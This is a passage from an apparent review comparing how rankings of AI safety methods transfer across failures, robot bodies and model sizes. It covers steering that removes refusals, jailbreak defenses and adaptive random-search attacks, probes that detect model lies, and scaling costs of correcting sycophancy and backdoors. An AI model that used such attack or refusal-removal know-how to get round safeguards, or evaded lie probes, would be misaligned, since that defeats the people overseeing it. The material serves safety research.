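*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applies the same five methods of steering a model through its hidden states to different failures, so the methods' rankings can be compared across them. Three of the methods use a difference between average hidden states, like the refusal vector described earlier. CAA adds a multiple of that difference, while DIM and ACE remove the hidden states' component along it. PCA and LAT instead use the direction along which the examples vary most.

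Siu and colleagues used each method to reduce hallucination, reduce social bias and remove refusals on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They included refusal removal, which makes a model less safe, to measure how easily someone could undo safety training. For each combination of method, goal and model, they report the share of headroom closed divided by the typical size of the unwanted changes in other behaviors. The rankings of the five methods by this ratio have the following Kendall rank correlations.

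| Behaviors compared | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and bias | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Refusal and hallucination | −0.33 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Refusal and bias | −0.33 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The two negative correlations cover only four methods, because the ratio for DIM on refusal in Gemma is missing. The mean of all nine correlations is 0.1, barely above the zero expected if the rankings were unrelated. Siu and colleagues also found no stable ranking across behaviors.

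Part of this disagreement may be noise. Most methods did little to reduce hallucination, and their rankings on it disagreed even between models, with correlations of −0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. The ratio is also a poor guide when a method makes a behavior worse, as four of the five methods did with hallucination in Gemma. The numerator is then negative, so larger side effects bring the ratio closer to zero and improve the method's rank.

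But some of the reversals are too large to come from near-ties. For removing refusals from Llama, ACE had a ratio of 7.91 and PCA 0.54. For reducing hallucination in the same model, PCA had 1.76 and ACE 0.33. A developer who had tested only refusal would have confidently chosen ACE, one of the weaker methods against hallucination. Chen and colleagues' coarse ordering held between tests of the same failure, but these results give little reason to expect it to hold between different failures.

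Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal and hallucination may suit different methods. A model either refuses or complies, so the two sets of hidden states may lie on opposite sides of a sharp boundary, which suits methods based on the difference between averages. Hallucination has many forms and may spread over several directions, which suits methods that look for variation. If so, a developer could measure how cleanly the two sets separate in the target model and choose a method accordingly. Siu and colleagues stress that their data can't confirm this explanation. The explanation also fits some results badly, since ACE had the highest ratio for hallucination in Qwen.

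How methods rank also depends on whether side effects count. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, most of them based on steering, for making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept. It measured how clearly the answers expressed the concept and how the models' fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety changed. Some steering methods had beaten a written instruction on earlier benchmarks, which covered few of these side effects. On this broader set of measures, no steering method made the models express the concept more strongly than the instruction did without also doing more damage. On prompts unlike those used to build the steering methods, the intended effect usually survived, but the side effects tended to grow. The concepts were mostly unrelated to safety, so the study is better evidence about measurement than about which method makes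 a model safer.

### Jailbreak defenses across attacks

Comparisons of jailbreak defenses usually find that none is best against every attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two earlier comparisons that reached this conclusion, one of nine defenses against 19 attacks and one of nine defenses against nine attacks. This is a weak claim, because it would be true even if one defense came first against 18 attacks and second against the nineteenth, and a developer could safely choose that defense.

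It is more useful to know how often the same defense wins. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) gives the best defense for every combination of target model and type of attack. The defense that the paper introduces won 73.4% of the combinations, another called RA-LLM won 23.5%, and two others shared the rest. If a developer picked the winner from one combination at random and used it in another, it would be the best choice there with probability

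0.734² + 0.235² + 0.030² + 0.001² ≈ 0.60

This is far from certain but much better than choosing blindly. The figure is probably too high for defenses in general, because inventors can tune a defense to the attacks they plan to test. It also counts only first places, so it doesn't measure how much protection the developer would lose the other 40% of the time.

The exceptions can be predictable. The new defense lowered the median harm score for 21 of 23 kinds of attack, with some of the largest drops for attacks that write the request in a cipher. But the median score for an attack called random search stayed at 8 on a scale that reaches 10. Random search adds a string of characters to the request and keeps changing the string until the model complies, so an attacker can adapt it to the defense. A developer who expects attackers to make many attempts should therefore give results on adaptive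 attacks more weight than their share of the benchmark gives them.

### Lie detectors across kinds of lie

Some safety methods monitor a model without changing it. One is the probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states and estimates, for example, whether the model is lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a test of eight published probes on new data, in which models play characters who contradict the facts. All eight are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the hidden state, and they differ mainly in their training data.

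Training data matters because lies usually come with other features that a probe can learn instead. In most datasets, true statements appear where a true statement is expected. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reverses this by telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements become the expected ones. Many probes presented as lie detectors failed on this test. A probe that had learned to detect surprising statements would do well on ordinary benchmarks but mislabel these examples, so its rank among other probes could change sharply.

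*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that developers should match probes to the kind of deception they want to catch. It compares using a single probe for ten deception datasets with using whichever probe does best on each. The single probe was chosen for its average performance on 50 examples from each of three datasets.

That comparison favors the second way, because each winner is picked and scored on the same results. Suppose 20 probes were equally accurate and their measured accuracies had independent errors of 2 points. The best of the 20 would appear about 3.7 points better than average on every dataset, and a different probe would usually come first each time. To measure the real benefit of specialized probes, researchers would have to choose each one on half of a dataset and score it on the other half.

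## Evidence across robot bodies and from simulation to hardware

A new robot body is a bigger change than a new benchmark, because a network that drives two wheels can't control eight leg joints. Researchers who want to compare safety methods across bodies therefore have to retrain every method on each one, usually in a physics simulator. In two large benchmarks of this kind, pairs of methods often changed order between bodies, and in one of them they did so almost as often as they would if the rankings were unrelated. In a third, which compared only three safety methods, the same method was the least safe on every body. Part of the instability comes from how the benchmarks decide which method is better.

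### Maximizing reward under a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns sensor readings into actions) to get more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost. For example, a robot might receive reward for moving toward a goal and a cost of 1 for each time step in a forbidden zone.

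The simplest approach is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, but the right weight is hard to find. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this on a simulated four-legged robot in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. With a weight of 1, the robot ignored the cost, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to get any reward.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend keeping the two numbers apart:

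maximize E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at time step t, E is the average over many episodes, and d is a limit the designer chooses. In the experiments, d was 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. Because the limit applies to the average, a robot with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth still meets the limit.

### How the methods enforce the limit

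Lagrangian methods use a growing penalty like the one for falls described earlier. The robot maximizes reward minus a weight λ times the excess cost, and after each round the algorithm updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. If η is 0.01 and the robot averages a cost of 45 against a limit of 25, λ rises by 0.2. By the time the cost is below the limit, λ may be too high, so cost and reward tend to oscillate. A variant borrowed from industrial controllers, PID-Lagrangian, also reacts to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that this small change made training much more stable.

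Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, calculates a new penalty at every update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. If there is none, it takes a step that only reduces cost. CPO comes with a guarantee about the worst case:

cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the update and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. ε is the most that one step under the new policy could change expected future cost, taken over all states. With typical values of 0.02 for δ and 0.99 for γ, the bound is d + 1,980ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee is empty once ε reaches about 0.05. In practice, CPO's safety therefore depends on how accurate its estimates are.

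Projection-based CPO, or PCPO, first takes the step that most improves reward, then moves the policy back to the nearest one that meets the limit. A safety layer leaves the policy alone and corrects individual actions. It replaces the action a_ref that the policy proposes with the solution to

minimize ½‖a − a_ref‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ d

where c is the current cost and g is a learned estimate of how the action will change it. The correction is quick to compute because the constraint is linear in the action, but it is only as good as that linear approximation.

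### A ranking that reversed

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method on a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. CPO held the cost close to the limit throughout training. The Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot, though it usually met the limit in the end.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) made it possible to repeat the comparison on harder problems. Its robots are Point (one motor for turning and one for moving), Car (two driven wheels) and Doggo (four legs with three controls each). They must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles whose positions change every episode. Ray and colleagues, one of whom had led the work on CPO, trained each method on 18 Safety Gym environments. They divided every score by that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no safety constraint.

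| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Ray and colleagues say that this contradicts the 2017 result. CPO also had the highest cost over training as a whole, so the contradiction doesn't arise only from measuring at the end of training instead of the middle. CPO exceeded the limit by the most on each of the three bodies. Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's approximations and infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones.

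Another possible cause of the reversal is that Ray and colleagues left out CPO's safety margin, which they mention when describing their methods but not when explaining the result. In most of the 2017 experiments, CPO had this margin because it constrained an inflated cost that included the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. The margin removed almost all of CPO's remaining error in 2017, but CPO nearly met the limit even without it. Leaving it out therefore probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, unless the margin matters much more in the harder environments. Training CPO with and without the margin in Safety Gym would settle this.

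The new order has held up fairly well. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian in three implementations, using the point and car robots on two tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the gap depended on the implementation. On one task with the point robot, CPO's cost was 1.10 times the limit in one implementation and 2.05 times the limit in another.

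### How often pairs change order

Ji and colleagues also trained eight safety methods on five robot bodies, adding an ant and a racecar to Safety Gym's three robots. Each robot had to press buttons, move in a circle, reach goals and push an object, for 20 combinations of body and task.

Ranking the methods requires a rule for trading reward against cost. Ray and colleagues rank every method that exceeds the cost limit below every method that stays within it. A full ranking also needs an order within each group, so suppose that methods within the limit rank by reward, with ties broken by cost, and methods over the limit rank by cost.

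Under this rule, pairs of methods in Ji and colleagues' results changed order in 47% of comparisons between two bodies on the same task (524 of 1,112, ignoring ties) and in 45% of comparisons between two tasks with the same body (375 of 834). If the rankings were unrelated, pairs would change order half the time. The Kendall rank correlation was only about 0.06 between bodies and 0.10 between tasks. A developer who chose a method for one robot from its rank on another would have done little better than choosing at random.

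Much of this is probably noise. All eight methods target the same cost limit, so their final costs cluster around it. On the goal task with the point robot, four of the eight finished within 10% of the limit, two above and two below. The rule ranks the two just above the limit below every method that stayed within it, regardless of reward. Ji and colleagues also found that costs and rewards fluctuated strongly during training on these tasks, so a method's rank could depend on when training stopped.

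The choice of rule matters a good deal. On the goal task, the share of pairs that changed order between bodies was as follows.

| Ranking rule | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|
| Limit first, then reward or cost | 46% |
| Cost alone | 51% |
| Reward alone | 36% |

On this task, most of the differences in how methods ranked by reward came from the ant. PID-Lagrangian earned the most reward on the ant and the least, or tied for the least, on the other four robots. Across those four, whose bodies are quite different, the order by reward changed in only 13% of comparisons, while the order by cost, the measure of safety, changed in 52%. The order by reward was less consistent on other tasks, changing across the same four robots in 34% of comparisons for pushing and 49% for circling.

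A stricter test avoids having to weigh reward against cost. It counts a method as better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Across the four tasks, this test decides roughly 200 of the comparisons between bodies, and the order reversed in just over a third of them. That is fewer reversals than chance would produce, but the test leaves more than 80% of the comparisons undecided. In those, the better method depends on how much reward the developer would give up for safety.

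### One reversal in numbers

On the goal task, the ranking of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian reverses between robot bodies. One reversal is genuine, while others depend on the cost limit. The table gives reward relative to unconstrained PPO and cost relative to the limit of 25. The last two columns show results for the same trained robots under a different limit.

| Robot | CPO, reward and cost | TRPO-Lagrangian, reward and cost | Better method | Limit 20% higher | Limit 30% lower |
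|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.18, 0.69 | CPO | CPO | CPO |
| Racecar | 1.18, 2.58 | 1.19, 0.77 | Lagrangian | Lagrangian | Lagrangian |
| Car | 0.78, 1.63 | 0.82, 1.09 | Lagrangian | Lagrangian | Lagrangian |
| Point | 0.78, 1.10 | 0.72, 0.91 | Lagrangian | CPO | Lagrangian |
| Ant | 0.19, 0.55 | 0.25, 0.74 | Lagrangian | Lagrangian | CPO |

On Doggo, CPO earned more reward at a lower cost. On the racecar, it earned slightly less reward at more than three times the cost. Any rule that favors higher reward and lower cost would therefore rank CPO ahead on Doggo and behind on the racecar.

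The result for the point robot is much less firm. CPO earned more reward but averaged 27.5 unsafe steps per episode, just over the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian averaged about 23. With a limit of 30, CPO would have been the better choice. Raising the limit therefore removes the disagreement between Point and Doggo but creates one between Point and Car. The methods would adapt to a new limit during training, so the last two columns show only how sensitive the ranking rule is to the limit.

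The Doggo results also show that the body alone doesn't determine which method wins. Under the same rule, CPO beat TRPO-Lagrangian on three of Doggo's four tasks in Ji and colleagues' tests. In Ray and colleagues' tests, CPO exceeded the limit most on Doggo, where it did so by even more than PPO. The two groups used different code and partly different tasks, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

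### Nine robots and a safety layer that backfired

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of bodies: a point, a swimmer, an ant, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a one-legged hopper, two robot arms and a drone. They trained seven safety methods twice on each body and set the cost limit at zero. No method could meet that limit on the goal task, so it is natural to rank them by cost alone. Pairs of methods changed order in 40% of comparisons between robots, which corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.21.

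The top of this ranking was more dependable than the average suggests. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than each of its six rivals on at least seven of the nine robots. A developer with a tenth robot would have good reason to expect TRPO-Lagrangian to be among the safest methods, but the robot might perform its task poorly. On the ant, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 35, compared with 60 for CPO.

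The safety layer was the least predictable method, and even the direction of its effect changed between robot bodies. On an arm with three joints, it reduced the cost from 23.9 without any safety method to 0.5, but on the ant it raised the cost from 8.0 to 46.0. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the layer's linear approximation, which works for simple bodies but not for the ant, whose movements depend on its actions in a more complicated way.

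Their other results partly support this explanation. On the goal task, the safety layer raised the cost on all four robots with legs and lowered it on the five without. The same split appeared when the hazards moved toward the robot. When the robots had to push a ball, however, the layer lowered the cost on the humanoid and the hopper and more than doubled it on an arm with six joints. Whether a robot has legs therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the layer will raise or lower the cost. A developer could measure the supposed cause directly by recording some movements of the target robot and checking how well a linear model predicts their cost.

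### Do simulated rankings match real ones?

All three benchmarks ran entirely in simulation, and their hazards are simple, such as circles on the floor that a robot must not enter. Achiam writes that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure is well designed, but not whether a system is safe enough for the real world. Ji and colleagues also warn that their results may not transfer to complex real applications.

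Robotics researchers have studied the step from simulation to hardware more closely for task success than for safety. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy common laboratory setups for two robots with arms. They tested policies trained on real data both in the simulator and on the real robots. They wanted the policies' order in simulation to match their order on the real robots, which didn't require a perfect copy of the laboratory. They adjusted the simulated motors until the same commands moved the robot's hand along nearly the same path as in reality, and used photographs of the real scene as backgrounds.

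Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of agreement that takes account of how much each mistake matters. Let R_i be policy i's real success rate. For each pair of policies,

rank violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the two orders disagree about the pair, otherwise 0

The mean maximum rank violation is the average of each policy's largest violation. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time on the real robot. If the simulator swaps the first two, the largest violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the mean is about 0.07. If it swaps the last two, the mean is about 0.27. The Kendall rank correlation is 0.33 in both cases, although the gap in success rates between the swapped policies is four times as large in the second. The mean maximum rank violation would also suit safety methods, with accident rates in place of success rates.

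In about 1,500 test episodes, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. *AutoEval* (2025), however, found that SIMPLER matched real results well only on some tasks, such as opening a drawer. A policy called Open-π0 did very badly at putting a toy eggplant in a simulated sink but often succeeded with a real one. The study concludes that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy. Such an interaction can change how policies rank.

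When methods are ranked under a cost limit, the same change to every method's cost can alter their order. Suppose that every method's cost were 20% higher on a real robot than in Ji and colleagues' simulation of the point robot on the goal task. TRPO-Lagrangian, which ranked first with a cost of 0.91 times the limit, would exceed the limit at 1.09 and drop to third. PCPO, which earned almost the same reward at a cost of 0.82, would stay just within the limit and rank first. A developer moving from simulation to hardware should therefore check how far each method stays below the limit, or train with a stricter limit than the real one.

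### Robots that follow written instructions

Open-π0 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The safe-learning benchmarks give little guidance about such models, because the robots in those benchmarks start with no skills and learn one task by trial and error, whereas a vision-language-action model has already learned many tasks from recorded examples. A method that prevents accidents during early exploration may therefore lose its advantage, and a method that corrects individual actions may become more useful.

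Rankings could also depend on how the designer defines an action. Ray and colleagues caution that methods which correct actions can be sensitive to this choice. Zhao and colleagues' safety layer adjusted the forces on an arm's joints, whereas the policies in SIMPLER choose where the hand should go. The change in cost might be close to linear in one kind of action and far from linear in the other, so a safety layer could rank differently even on the same arm.

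None of these studies compares several safety methods on several real robots. The three safety benchmarks compare methods across robot bodies only in simulation, while SIMPLER and *AutoEval* use real robots but measure task success. Their evidence therefore can't establish whether the safest method on a simulated arm is also the safest on a real arm or a real legged robot.

Such a comparison may now be practical for robot arms. *AutoEval* describes a system that runs tests on real robots automatically and cuts the time people spend on them by more than 99%. Researchers could use a similar system to test a few safety methods on two or three arms, with soft obstacles and sensors that count contacts. They would need to repeat the training as well as the tests, since the same method can end up more or less safe from one training run to the next.

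## Evidence across model sizes

Companies often release the same language model in several sizes, so researchers can change a model's size while keeping most other features of the setting the same. Li's March 2026 comparison is the most direct test of whether a ranking holds across sizes. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, using the same data and code for every method.

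### Nine of ten pairs changed order

Li tried five methods on both the 1.5-billion and the 7-billion model. The simplest, supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the model to reproduce correct worked answers. SimPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as DPO does, but without DPO's frozen copy of the original model. If p is the probability of an answer under the model in training and p₀ its probability under the frozen copy, the two methods try to increase these margins:

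DPO margin = β·[log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))]

SimPO margin = β·[log p(better)/length(better) − log p(worse)/length(worse)] − γ

Here β sets the strength of the training signal, and γ is the minimum lead for the better answer. SimPO divides by length because each added token lowers an answer's probability. The remaining two methods, IPO and KTO, are closely related to DPO. IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad.

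The table gives the percentage of problems each treated model solved on the GSM8K test.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters the order was SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO. At 7 billion it was SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SFT. Only IPO and KTO kept their relative order. The other nine pairs reversed, so the Kendall rank correlation is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Two random orders of five methods would be at least this strongly reversed about one time in 24.

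SimPO came last at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trailing SFT by 8, 16 and 11 points. Nothing in these results suggested that the ranking would change in a larger model, so testing all three sizes instead of one would have made a developer more confident in the wrong choice.

A sixth method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own attempts, overtook SFT at a smaller size. It trailed SFT by 1.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters and led it by 3.6 at 1.5 billion. Li attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems by itself to have good attempts to learn from. Li did not train this method at 3 or 7 billion because it needs two processors per run, so the 7-billion ranking does not include the method that ranked first at 1.5 billion.

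### How much of the reversal is real

Apart from the fact that Li measured mathematics and not safety, there are reasons to doubt that size caused the whole reversal.

Li changed the training technique along with the size. In the main comparison, Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small matrices added to them. Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways. The results for SFT and SimPO differed by no more than 0.3 points, and those for DPO by 1.6, which is within the variation between runs. This makes LoRA an unlikely cause, but it can't be ruled out because Li lacked the resources to train all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model. Li also used one learning rate for every method at every size, and a method could rank lower on a larger model only because it needed a different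 rate there.

Each score at 7 billion parameters effectively comes from a single run. Because of a software bug, changing the random seed did not change the order of the training data, so repeated runs gave identical models. Li fixed the bug and repeated the training at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion. After the fix, two DPO runs at 3 billion differed by four points.

The scoring method matters more than either of these. The scores above count an answer only if it is in the required format. Li also reports lenient scores, for which the scorer looks for the number anywhere in the response. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two scores compare as follows.

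| Method | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

SimPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.68, well within the error of a 1,319-problem test, and SimPO drops from first place to fourth. With lenient scores at both sizes, the Kendall rank correlation rises from −0.8 to −0.2.

Lenient scoring makes errors too, though. SimPO scored higher under the strict rule, which can happen only if the lenient scorer rejected some correct, properly formatted answers, probably because it extracted a different number from the text. If every method gets the higher of its two scores, the strict order returns and SimPO leads SFT by 5.5 points. The safest conclusion is that SFT and DPO changed order between model sizes, since they did so under both rules. By the lenient scores, SFT led DPO by 5.8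 points at 1.5 billion parameters and trailed it by 4.7 at 7 billion.

At 3 billion parameters, even the direction of SFT's effect depends on the scorer. The untreated model got 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one, because most of its correct answers were in the wrong format. SFT raised the strict score to about 18% and lowered the lenient score to 44%. Comparisons of safety methods could have the same problem if the judge looks for a standard refusal phrase, since some methods teach the phrase better than others.

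On tasks outside the training data, the treated models scored so similarly that there was hardly any ranking to transfer between model sizes. MATH was a near-tie, as described earlier, and the models' average scores on three general reasoning benchmarks differed by at most 0.47 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.71 at 7 billion.

### Two models of the same size

A model with 7 billion parameters solves 76% of problems before treatment, compared with 31% for one with 1.5 billion, and a method's rank might depend on that skill. If so, rankings should also change between models of the same size with different abilities.

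Two studies suggest that results can differ between models of the same size. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports general chat scores for six methods on models with 3 billion parameters. SimPO came last on SmolLM and first on Llama 3.2, but this result is shaky because all the methods except the winner scored within about 0.1 points of one another on SmolLM. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) measured how often the trained model favored the better of two answers. SimPO beat DPO by 3.2 points on one 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.2 on another. The study attributes the difference to the starting models, because one that already ranks most answers correctly barely moves away during training from the frozen copy of itself that DPO uses as a reference, so the copy does little harm.

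Deniz and colleagues similarly found that a model's safety training affected its safety results more than its size did. They compared models of different sizes from the same families, and models that shared a base but had different training afterwards. A study should therefore report a model's family, earlier training and untreated score as well as its size.

### A safety method that led at five sizes

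The best evidence that a safety ranking can hold across sizes comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each request. A separate model scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely:

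advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) / group standard deviation

The method learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score. Suppose each of G answers is safe with probability p. The chance that the group contains both safe and unsafe answers is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model answers a request safely with probability p, the chance that a group of eight answers includes both safe and unsafe ones is 99% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 5%, and 8% when p is 1%. GRPO therefore gets the least training signal from requests that the model nearly always answers unsafely. In preliminary tests, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the groups contained only unsafe answers.

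Their own method, Beacon, adds a safe example answer for every harmful request, so the model has something to imitate even when all its own answers are bad. It also discards the least informative answers and rewards usefulness on harmless requests. In their tests on five sizes of Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Beacon had the lowest safety error at every size. The safety error is the average of three harmful-response rates and one rate of needless refusal. Beacon lowered it by 16 to 30 points compared with the untreated models.

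For the 4-billion and 8-billion models, they give the results of all eight methods.

| Method | Safety error, 4 billion | Safety error, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 22.6 | 19.6 |
| Beacon | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| SafeKey | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| STAR-1 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| SafePath | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 15.5 |
| DirectRefusal | 26.1 | 23.0 |
| SafeChain | 31.6 | 29.4 |

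The two orders agree on 25 of the 28 pairs, so the Kendall rank correlation is 0.79. Without Beacon, whose inventors ran the tests, it is still 0.71. The top two methods and the bottom two keep the same ranks at both sizes. This is much closer agreement than Li found, but the larger model is only twice the size of the smaller one, while Li's reversal appeared over a step of almost five times.

Switching to a different model family changed the ranking of methods slightly more than doubling the model's size did. The correlation between the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 is 0.71.

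Compared with no treatment, plain GRPO made the 8-billion-parameter model better and the 4-billion-parameter model worse. This apparent reversal comes entirely from one benchmark, StrongREJECT, where the smaller model's harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 32%. Its rate fell on the other two benchmarks, so the StrongREJECT result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

The formula for mixed groups may explain GRPO's rank. On two DeepSeek-style models, which gave harmful answers to at least half of the test requests before treatment, GRPO came second and third of the eight methods. On the two Qwen3 models, which were harmful less often, it came fourth and sixth. GRPO would have had more mixed groups to learn from on the DeepSeek-style models. This explanation was formed after the results were known and rests on four models, but a researcher could test it by counting mixed groups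 on a new model before training.

### The sign holds more often than the gap

Other studies of safety methods at several sizes mostly compare one method with no treatment or with a single rival. The broadest is the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents invented the methods. The leading methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the researchers did not retest the runners-up. Rerunning the second- and third-placed methods on the same larger models would test whether the ranking holds.

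The same researchers also ran separate searches on a 32-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model, which ended with scores of 21.6 and 38.7. These searches don't test whether the ranking of methods holds across model sizes either, because the agents developed different methods for each model and the models came from different families.

*EOPSA* (2026) reports that its method raised average safety from 79.6% to 99.2% on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and from 74.0% to 99.7% on one with 32 billion. These gains closed 96% and 99% of the gap to 100%, so here the size of the effect was also similar across model sizes. On the 14-billion model, needless refusals rose from 1.6% to 6.6%.

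In two studies, the order of the methods held across model sizes, but the size of the advantage changed a great deal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages. On harmful requests unlike those in training, the staged version's rate of harmful responses was lower by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. The staged version's rate stayed between 2% and 8%, while standard DPO got much worse as the model grew. A developer who tested only the smallest model would probably have called the methods equal and chosen the simpler one. Each result comes from one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a change from 1.6 to 29 points is hard to attribute to noise.

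A method's lead can also shrink as models grow. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests a method that adds reflections on safety to the text a model first learns from. This method had the lowest rate of successful attacks at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. It was also better at recognizing unsafe content than a model with safety training only at the end, but that model improved quickly with size. If that trend continued, the advantage in recognizing unsafe content might be too small on a much larger model to justify processing so much more text.

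### How fast the cost of a correction grows

Comparisons at a few sizes show whether an order changed within the tested range. To predict what happens beyond it, a developer needs to know how each method's cost or effect grows. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the effort needed to bring a model down to a fixed failure rate, and fitting it with

B = a·N^α

where B is the effort, N is the number of parameters, a is the cost at the reference size and α is the exponent. If α is 0.5, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times the effort. Canale compares α with 1 because the computing power for training a model on a fixed amount of text is proportional to N. With an exponent below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of that budget. With an exponent above 1, the share grows without limit.

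Canale then measured α in two studies, registering the analysis and decision rules in advance. The main study used Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the same training recipe at every size. Canale trained each model until its failure rate met a target, such as at most 10% false answers, at two consecutive checks. The model's general knowledge also had to stay within two points of its starting level. The other study reanalyzed published data on small text classifiers. The table gives the exponents for computing power, with intervals adjusted for testing several risks at once.

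| Failure corrected | Exponent α | Interval | Cost at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | × 0.9 |
| Power seeking and similar stated preferences | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | × 3.0 |
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | × 4.0 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | × 7.8 |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | × 10 |

The first three exponents are clearly below 1. For the last two, the data can't show whether correcting the failure takes a growing or shrinking share of the budget.

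The largest model began almost at the 10% target, which makes the result for false answers look better than it is. Before treatment, it chose the false answer 12% of the time, compared with 53% for the smallest model. When Canale set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57. A repeat on Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters again gave exponents below 1 for both false answers and stated preferences, but the result for stated preferences depended on the smallest model.

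The share of answers that agreed with the user's opinion rose from 61% on the smallest untreated model to 96% on the largest. Yet as models grew, most needed a similar number of training examples or fewer to correct this. The untreated failure rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a model will need.

### Why small models can give too low an estimate

Canale proves that a curve fitted to small models underestimates the cost on large ones if the total is a sum of several power laws. Suppose sycophancy is really several behaviors, each with its own a and α. The slope of the total cost on a graph with logarithmic axes is a weighted average of the separate exponents, where each weight is that behavior's share of the cost. As the model grows, the behaviors with the largest exponents make up more of the cost, so the slope rises. In symbols,

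change in slope per unit of log N = variance of the exponents, weighted by share of cost

A variance can't be negative, so the slope never falls. It stays constant only if all the exponents are equal.

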